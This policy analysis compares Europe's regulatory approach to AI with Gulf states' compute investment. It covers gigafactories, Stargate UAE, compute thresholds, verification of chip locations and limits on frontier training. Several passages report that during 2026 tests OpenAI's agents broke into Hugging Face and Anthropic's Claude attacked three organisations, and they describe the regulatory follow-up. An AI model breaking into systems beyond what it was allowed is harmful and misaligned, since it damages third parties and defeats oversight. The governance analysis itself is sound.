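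The EU's seven gigafactories would have at least 600,000 chips. The first phase of Stargate UAE would use about 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips, which would need 200 MW of IT power and, at Epoch AI's standard cost, $7.6 billion. At those rates, the gigafactories would need 1.2 GW and about $46 billion. The EU's €30 billion (roughly $34 billion) would cover three-quarters of that. Even if fully funded, the gigafactories would provide only about 6% of the capacity that *Europe 2031* projects for the continent in 2031, so private projects will largely determine Europe's share.

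The EU's gigafactory programme has also been slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare it with OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. In June 2025 Abilene received its first Nvidia chips, and the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in gigafactories. By December Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 chips, while the Commission was still preparing its call for bids. In November 2026 EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, moved the deadline for the four smaller sites to February 2027 so that member states could finish their budgets.

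According to Agence Europe, the gigafactories should start operating within 18 months of their contracts being signed, so by late 2028 if that happens in spring 2027. The smaller ones may start with only 25,000 chips. If those were Nvidia's Rubin chips, each site would open with about 200,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the compute in the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi that could be ready around the same time.

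European firms may operate the gigafactories. A group that includes Nokia and Telia is bidding for one, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026). But most of the chips will probably be American. CDE Almería, a Spanish documentation centre on the EU, reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the sites. Europe would then depend on some of the same suppliers as the Gulf states.

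The AI Act is probably not the main reason for Europe's small share. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the returns on a 100 MW data centre in ten countries and found that the wait for power mattered most. A one-year delay cost a US site about $540 million over its life, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. Finland ranked near the top and Germany came last, although both apply the same Act. The model does not include the cost of AI rules, so it does not rule out an effect. But a developer that sells in Europe has to follow the Act even if it builds and trains elsewhere.

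### What AI rules the Gulf states have

The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, years before most governments had one, but it has preferred guidance to binding rules. Its 2024 AI charter sets out principles such as safety, privacy and human oversight, with no penalties. Binding rules do apply to personal data. A 2021 federal law protects it, and the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws, has regulated its use by autonomous systems since 2023.

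Saudi Arabia's approach is similar. Its data authority, SDAIA, published ethical principles for AI in 2023 and offers badges to organisations that follow them. The kingdom's data protection law has more force, with fines of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million). At the end of 2025, neither country had a general AI law requiring developers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia both bought computing capacity early. In July 2023 the Emirati company G42 agreed to pay the American company Cerebras about $100 million for the first of a planned series of supercomputers, although the machine was in California. In August the Financial Times reported that Saudi Arabia had bought at least 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips through a public university. Nvidia could not meet demand at the time, and most European governments had no comparable plans.

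In April 2025 Saudi officials proposed a "Global AI Hub Law" that would let some data centres in the kingdom operate under the laws of a foreign customer's country. This could attract foreign governments and companies worried about Saudi access to their data, but the kingdom would give up part of the legal authority a host country normally has over machines on its territory.

### Why the contrast is imperfect

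China built compute at scale and regulated AI early. It began its national data-centre strategy in 2021, and its rules for generative AI services took effect in August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act became law. A company that offers the public a chatbot able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, and the output must reflect "core socialist values". Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The rules exempt models not offered to the public in China, which gives developers more freedom in research.

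South Korea is a US ally, so it is included here only for comparison. It passed a general AI law in December 2024, and ten months later Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and four large companies. The law, which took effect in January 2026, is much weaker than the EU's. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year. The law's safety duties start at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, ten times the threshold at which a model normally has extra safety duties in the EU.

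| Government | Main AI rules | Strongest penalty | State-backed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, law since August 2024 | For model developers, 3% of worldwide turnover or removal from the market | Up to seven gigafactories out to tender in 2026 |
| China | Rules for public generative AI services, since August 2023 | Suspension of the service | National data-centre hubs, planned since 2021 |
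| South Korea | General AI law, in force since January 2026 | About $20,000, after a grace period | Up to 50,000 Nvidia chips for the government, announced in October 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | Non-binding charter, 2024 | None under the charter | First 200 MW of Stargate UAE in testing, December 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | Non-binding principles, 2023 | None under the principles | Humain's projects, mostly planned or in early construction |

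Europe and the Gulf are also mixed cases. European governments have bought supercomputers jointly since 2018. The Emirati investment firm MGX is helping to fund one of Europe's largest planned compute sites, a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris, in partnership with a French state bank, Nvidia and Mistral, France's leading AI developer.

### Setting conditions on models sold at home

A government can set conditions on AI models without owning compute if AI companies want access to its market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training.

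Smaller markets can also put pressure on AI developers by restricting access to their products. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Both restored access within weeks, after the company promised safeguards. Neither country relied on a general AI law or threatened the data centres on its soil. The United Arab Emirates could also block a chatbot, as it has long blocked WhatsApp voice calls, so Europe differs mainly in having published duties that developers must meet before anything goes wrong.

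China has gone furthest in keeping out foreign models. Apple offered AI features based partly on ChatGPT in other countries, but for iPhones in China it turned to Alibaba, whose chairman confirmed the partnership in February 2025. China can do without foreign models because Chinese companies offer good ones. A European ban on American models would leave European businesses with fewer alternatives, so the more those businesses depend on American models, the less credible the threat of a ban is.

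Regulation gives a state little influence over a company that is willing to leave its market. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot after the company replied that European law did not apply to it. Italians could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models or use them through other companies.

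### Securing capacity in a shortage

Early investment has worked better for securing chips. Saudi Arabia reportedly bought its 3,000 H100s during the shortage of 2023, and in 2025 promises to invest in American projects helped G42 and Humain get approval for far more. The EU's 2025 trade deal with the United States also included a plan to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, though the plan is of little use until sites exist to hold them.

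South Korea's example suggests that an AI law does not stop a country from getting chips. If all 260,000 promised chips matched the Blackwell Ultra, they would amount to about 650,000 H100-equivalents, more than seven times the amount approved for G42 in November 2025. Nvidia and its customers planned the deliveries over several years, so this is announced capacity. Unlike Gulf companies, South Korean companies needed no US export licence. Money and good relations with the United States seem to be a better explanation of who got chips than whether a country had AI rules.

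Having chips on a state's territory does not guarantee service to its residents in a shortage. OpenAI is free to use chips in Abu Dhabi to serve customers anywhere, unless its contracts restrict this. The EU's plan offers more protection, because governments would buy a set amount of computing time from the gigafactories and could give it to universities, start-ups and public bodies.

### Influencing developers' conduct

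In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories to that chapter must give the AI Office a written plan for managing severe risks and a report on each covered model. Several of them had already published similar plans, so signing probably changed their conduct less than it might appear. But they could drop those earlier plans at will, whereas a regulator can check their commitments under the code.

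During tests in summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three other organisations. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post.

The AI Office has since become more active. It sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions in November about how many incidents had occurred, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

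OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the Commission. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents that happened during testing, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. By 6 December the Commission had made the companies answer questions, but had not announced a fine or ordered either to change its practices.

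The AI Office may also lack the staff to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pour Demain, a policy group, recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups warn that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. States that prioritise governance therefore need some compute and many more experts to enforce their rules.

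No Gulf government is publicly known to have gotten a developer to explain a safety incident or change how it tests models. The Emirati government could threaten OpenAI's power supply in Abu Dhabi, but it has shown no sign of wanting to do so for safety. China's regulators do shape models in detail. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. The regulators have this power mainly because DeepSeek's staff and offices are in China, and they would still have it if DeepSeek rented all its chips abroad.

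Expertise can give a state influence without a binding law. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that testers from US and British government institutes had found security flaws in its products, which it then fixed. The British institute had no legal power to demand access. OpenAI cooperated because the testers were useful to it, and it could have stopped at any time.

### Having a seat in international talks

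States have been able to join international talks on AI safety without large data centres or strict AI laws. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in November 2023, before either had announced a gigawatt-scale site. Kenya and Rwanda also signed it. A year later, Kenya became a founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes, but neither Gulf state did.

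Investment does help a state in talks about hardware. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which have money and energy to offer, joined the following month. A country can also earn a place by controlling one essential step in the supply chain. The Netherlands took part in the first meeting as the home of ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines.

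The EU can offer a working law as a model in talks about safety. After the US midterm elections in November 2026, it renewed its push for a global pact, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said it was working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. But the EU had so far failed to secure a pact or persuade President Trump, whose country has most of the leading developers and nearly three-quarters of the compute.

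### The best case for each approach

Supporters of investment can argue that a state's rules are weak if it cannot do without the companies it regulates. A Commission report presented to the European Parliament in June 2026, quoted by ABC News, predicts that European businesses and public bodies will keep relying on American AI, and warns that this exposes data to foreign access and puts services at risk. If an American company or the US government cut Europe off, a fine would not restore the service. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments and companies would be more reluctant to cut Europe off if it owned a meaningful share of the world's compute.

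That deterrent works only if the state can use the machines itself. A European gigafactory full of Nvidia chips would help in a dispute with OpenAI because it could run open-weight models. But Europe could not use it to make OpenAI hand over its latest model, and a long dispute with the United States would stop the supply of new chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues go further and argue that the countries that host the buildout will shape who controls AI and what values it contains. The evidence for this is weak for a site such as Stargate UAE, where the tenant and the chip supplier are both American.

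The case for regulation is that most people encounter AI as users, and rules can protect them wherever the chips are. Living near a data centre does not protect an Emirati from dangerous advice given by a chatbot that runs there. If OpenAI tests a model more thoroughly to satisfy the EU's AI Office and then releases the same model everywhere, Emiratis benefit from European rules. A state with many chips and no expert regulator may earn rent from foreign tenants while its citizens rely on other countries for protection.

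Regulation also costs much less than building compute. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026) reports that the Commission considers €4–5 billion the minimum for one gigafactory. Employing 160 specialists at €200,000 each would cost €32 million a year, less than 1% of that amount. A government that can afford a gigafactory or a large hosted campus can therefore also afford a capable regulator. Poorer states face a harder choice because they may have too few experts to staff both a regulator and a national computing programme.

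### What evidence would separate the two views

The Commission's cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could soon provide the clearest evidence. If the companies change how they test models worldwide, Europe will have influenced frontier development through its market, without having much compute. If they win on the research exemption, or release their best models in Europe late or not at all, the argument that building compute gives a state more influence will be much stronger. Delays would be hard to interpret, since companies also hold back products for commercial reasons.

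A serious compute shortage would reveal more about the Gulf states' influence over AI than another construction announcement. Suppose OpenAI had to limit use worldwide after Stargate UAE opened. If Emirati hospitals and ministries kept their access while similar customers in Europe lost it, hosting would have secured access that regulation could not. The contracts may already specify who gets priority, so publishing those terms would provide useful evidence even without a shortage.

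South Korea could help separate the effects of regulation from those of compute. Its grace period on fines could end in January 2027, while the chips Nvidia promised should arrive over several years. If foreign developers answer South Korean regulators more fully as the country's compute grows, while the law and the market stay roughly the same, that would suggest that investment increases its influence. If their answers improve only when fines begin, the law would be the more likely cause.

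## Would more host countries make frontier AI harder to limit?

The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models that companies offer in Europe, but a model can do damage before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during tests. Some researchers and company leaders therefore want to limit development itself, by capping the compute used in training, slowing research or pausing it. More host countries would make such limits harder to enforce, because one frontier training run needs such a small share of the world's chips that a handful of sites outside the rules could carry it out.

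### Why regulators would start with chips

Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating AI through compute because chips can be detected, counted and withheld from particular users, and few companies make them. They credit Hwang with an early version of this argument in 2018. Because chips have known speeds, an inspector who counts them can calculate how large a model a site could train in a month.

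A government could use these properties only to learn who is training what, or it could enforce a limit through the hardware. Manufacturers could build chips that communicate at full speed only within an approved group, to prevent anyone from joining them into a large cluster. Regulators could issue each chip a digital licence that expires unless they renew it. A large training run could also require several key holders to sign before it starts, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues call this last idea speculative and disagree among themselves about which of the measures are desirable.

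### What cloud operators can check

Heim and colleagues would give cloud operators much of the work of enforcing limits. Banks already check customers' identities and report suspicious payments, and cloud operators could do the same for large training runs. Operators can measure how much compute a customer uses but can't normally see whether the customer ran a particular safety test, so they could enforce a cap on training compute more easily than a duty to train safely.

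Governments have tried only parts of this. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the proposed rule on identifying customers never took effect. The export rule of November 2026 requires suppliers to ask whether large customers are Chinese, but not whether their models are safe.

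Six American AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The same month, Anthropic's chief executive voluntarily committed the company to "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Because their access comes from the developer, such evaluators could examine a training run in Abu Dhabi as easily as one in Texas, but only if the developer agrees to admit them.

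### How long a frontier training run takes

The first phase of Stargate UAE is a useful test of how much compute a limit would have to cover. Epoch AI projects 253,000 H100-equivalents on 200 MW of IT power there, though none were running in mid-November 2026. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second, and a well-run training job might use 40% of that speed:

253,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second

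10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 10<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 12 days

With 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles a chip's peak speed, the run could take about a week. Either way, the site could quickly train a model like most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, which Kaplan says took under 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That total includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

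A developer willing to wait three months would need only about 32,000 H100-equivalents, drawing roughly 25 MW. If the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold in 2026, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The first phase in Abu Dhabi would be 0.5% of that, and the three-month cluster less than 0.1%. The success of a limit on training can therefore depend heavily on a country with a negligible share of world compute.

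The strongest models probably need more compute. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, which the Abu Dhabi site could do in five weeks. He guesses that the model Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027 will need 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which would take the site nearly six months.

The calculation also leaves out most of what a developer needs. At late October's rental price for Nvidia's B300, the 12-day run would cost about $210 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Besides a final training run, that bill covers experiments, failed attempts, other models and serving customers. A developer also needs good training data and people who can repair a run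 when it goes wrong, as DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei's chips showed. A host government that took over a site would be unlikely to produce a frontier model in 12 days, but an experienced developer that moved a planned run there might.

### Why the limit would have to keep falling

Better software weakens any fixed limit on training compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year. If that continues, a developer with up-to-date methods could match a model trained today with 10<sup>26</sup> operations by training for three months on about 5,400 H100-equivalents next year. The year after, it would need about 900, which is close to the upper estimate for Kazakhstan's national supercomputer.

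Legal compute thresholds have not kept up with AI development. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The abandoned US Diffusion Rule used 10<sup>26</sup> to identify "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warns that a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold alone would miss some capable models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> since June. A lower threshold would cover more models, but many more sites could train a model that reaches it, because 3,200 H100-equivalents could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in three months.

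A gigawatt campus is hard to hide, but a 25 MW cluster may look like any other commercial data centre, which weakens the argument that dangerous training is easy to see. backslashN worries that some plans for an international slowdown depend on inspectors being able to watch every cluster capable of training a dangerous model, which may already be impossible. This worry is overstated if the most dangerous abilities appear only in models that need several times 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. But the period in which inspectors can rely on a cluster's size to detect dangerous training is getting shorter.

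Another option is to limit what models can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that loss doesn't capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't measure loss by counting chips, so they would need access to the developer.

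### Would a pause in one country move training abroad?

Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could migrate to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt the same rules. The closest real example is China, whose developers couldn't buy the best chips at home and rented about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad in 2026. They were responding to a hardware shortage rather than a safety rule, but they showed that developers will move their training when they can.

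During an American pause, a developer would find it harder to move all its work abroad than to move a single training run. The 18% of world compute outside the United States and China would be about 9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, most of it already in use. If OpenAI's compute grew with the market, it would need about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, nearly half of that total, to continue all its work. Large new sites take 18 months to two years to build. A three-month training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would use less than 0.4% of the capacity outside the two countries, and a developer can send its model and code over a fast link within hours.

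A pause of a few months would therefore move some training runs but few whole companies. A ban lasting years could move both, because other countries would have time to build compute infrastructure. A ban would encourage American companies to leave if it covered only training in the United States, but not if it covered their training anywhere.

In November, Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He prefers to slow development while keeping export controls and seeking safety agreements with China. His argument is much stronger for China, which has its own developers and chipmakers, than for the Gulf states, whose largest projects rely on American companies.

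### Could the United States prevent the move?

The US government could do a lot to stop American companies from relocating. If Congress forbade them to train models above a limit anywhere, OpenAI and Oracle would have to obey in Abu Dhabi as well as in Texas. About half of the foreign data-centre investment that Richardson and colleagues counted is in sites that American companies operate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could refuse new chips to any site that helped a company break the limit.

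But refusing chips works too slowly to stop a run that is about to begin. A large site denied new chips would take around two years to fall behind the frontier, while the run in Abu Dhabi would take 12 days. The 35,000 chips that G42 got permission to buy in November 2025 could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a month. G42 has strong reasons not to use them that way, since its approval expires in April 2027 and it wants more chips. A developer that expected no further American chips would have less reason to hold back.

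Some compute is already beyond American control. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, enough to fill about 20 clusters of the three-month size. Huawei's site at Horinger could supply two more. American pressure could therefore keep China's total compute low without preventing an individual training run.

The United States would also have to want a limit. Its current export rules restrict who may use chips, but no published condition caps the size of models American companies may train abroad. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety around the time of his September accord with American developers, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The United States could use its control over suppliers and operators to enforce its own limit on American companies, but that control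 gives other governments no way to impose one.

### Would host states have to join an agreement?

The United States and China host about 82% of the world's AI compute, so an agreement between them would cover most of it. The compute elsewhere would still be enough for about 280 clusters of 32,000 H100-equivalents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends concentrating chips in fewer places, partly because fewer countries and operators would then need to take part.

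Adding hosts increases the chance that at least one refuses an agreement or cheats on it. If each country had an independent 95% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them kept it would be 90% with two countries and 36% with 20. Real governments influence each other, and a threat to withhold chips could make many of them comply, but a developer looking for a site needs only one willing host.

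Host states might not have to sign the main agreement. OpenAI could report its own workloads in Abu Dhabi, and the United States could make inspections a condition of chip exports, as it already does for operators in its validated end-user scheme. But inspectors would still need the host's consent to enter a building, and the host could forbid a company to share its records. In practice, large hosts would have to accept the checks, either in a treaty or in separate deals with the United States.

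The Emirati idea of putting the most sensitive data centres inside mountains could make limits on frontier AI harder to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises against placing AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because that would make inspection much harder. A host country could reduce this problem by keeping military computers away from those that train frontier models.

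There is currently no agreement to limit frontier AI that host countries could join. The United States and China moved towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents during Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help after an accident but wouldn't limit training.

### How well location checks and inspections work

Any agreement would need ways to find out where chips are and how they are used. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, assess methods that governments or companies could introduce within about a year. They designed these methods for export controls but think they could also help verify an international agreement.

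| Method | What it checks | State of development in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Whether the listed chips are present | Established, but BIS has few staff | Owners can stage a site with fakes |
| Live video inspection | The same, from a distance | Similar methods exist for nuclear sites | AI can generate false video |
| Random return requests | Whether an owner can deliver a named chip within 24–48 hours | Proposed | Needs a chip register and trained staff |
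| Delay-based location check | Roughly where a running chip is | Prototype for H100s; Nvidia is developing its own | Doesn't work in shipping or storage |
| Audit of cloud records | How much compute each customer received | Proposed | Needs access to the operator's records |

On-site inspection gives the strongest evidence, but inspectors need to examine the hardware closely. According to a 2026 US indictment, men linked to the server maker Super Micro hid a smuggling scheme by filling a site with non-working replicas that carried real-looking serial numbers. One of them allegedly posed as a law firm assistant during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that the machines run, examining labels for tampering, and checking on arrival that the company's representatives are the people it named in advance.

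Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose the owner of 100,000 chips has secretly moved 10% of them elsewhere. A random sample of 30 serial numbers would include at least one missing chip with 96% probability (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>). If only 1% were missing, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for a similar probability. Sampling works only if the inspectors pick the serial numbers and the owner has no time to bring the chips back.

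Checks that use signal delay to estimate a chip's location could cover far more chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and a network of trusted servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. Each chip would be identified by its own cryptographic key, but someone could still disguise its location by rerouting traffic or taking control of a server.

Nvidia's views on such checks are unclear. Its industry association called the tracking required by the proposed Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately assured him they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster's account is plausible because Nvidia is already developing location checks.

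A House committee passed the Chip Security Act unanimously in March 2026, and negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed stricter chip measures for that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the Act allows up to a year before its requirements begin and permits "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random. The second objection is more serious because an owner who knows an audit's date can prepare for it.

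Even perfect location checks would not enforce a limit on training, because they don't show what a chip is doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company record the chips, hours, user and purpose of every workload, so that auditors can check how much compute goes to improving capabilities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how developers divide their compute.

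Dean and Larsen acknowledge that basic records would not withstand determined cheating, but think additional checks could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a developer's total compute, the error for OpenAI at the end of 2025 would have been about 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a month. Such audits could slow a company's overall research much more reliably than they could rule out one secret run.

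Nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. AI inspectors would need to look for undeclared sites as well as declared ones, using chip sales, power records and intelligence. Each new host with a large data-centre industry would add places to search.

### The dangers of concentration

Keeping frontier compute in one or two countries would make a limit easier to check, but it would give those countries great power over everyone else. Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could use central control of compute to suppress dissent or favour particular companies. Hackers could also target a remote shutdown mechanism. If only the United States and China had enough compute for frontier training, other governments would have little say in whether the two slowed down or raced.

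Companies could abuse concentrated power too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself and argues that competition among a few lightly regulated companies leads to the worst outcomes. More host countries would not solve that problem by themselves. Stargate UAE adds a host country, but its operators and tenant already belong to the small group of companies Karpf criticises.

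Wider hosting could make shared rules easier to accept. A country with no large data centres may see a limit on training as a way for leading countries to keep their advantage. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed a similar problem by promising states without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology, while those states accepted inspections. Access to AI chips could serve the same purpose. The United Arab Emirates, an important host, has already agreed to audits and outside monitoring in return for American chips.

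Hosts could also compete for tenants by offering weaker rules, and a government that has paid for a gigawatt of data centers will not want them empty. How much a limit would cost a host depends on what it forbids. In Dean and Larsen's example, a slowdown cuts the share of compute for capabilities research from 66% to 20%, while 51% serves customers. The chips stay in use, so the host can still collect rent and sell electricity. It would be much harder to persuade Abu Dhabi to accept a pause that left the chips idle, because unused servers go out of date as quickly as busy ones.
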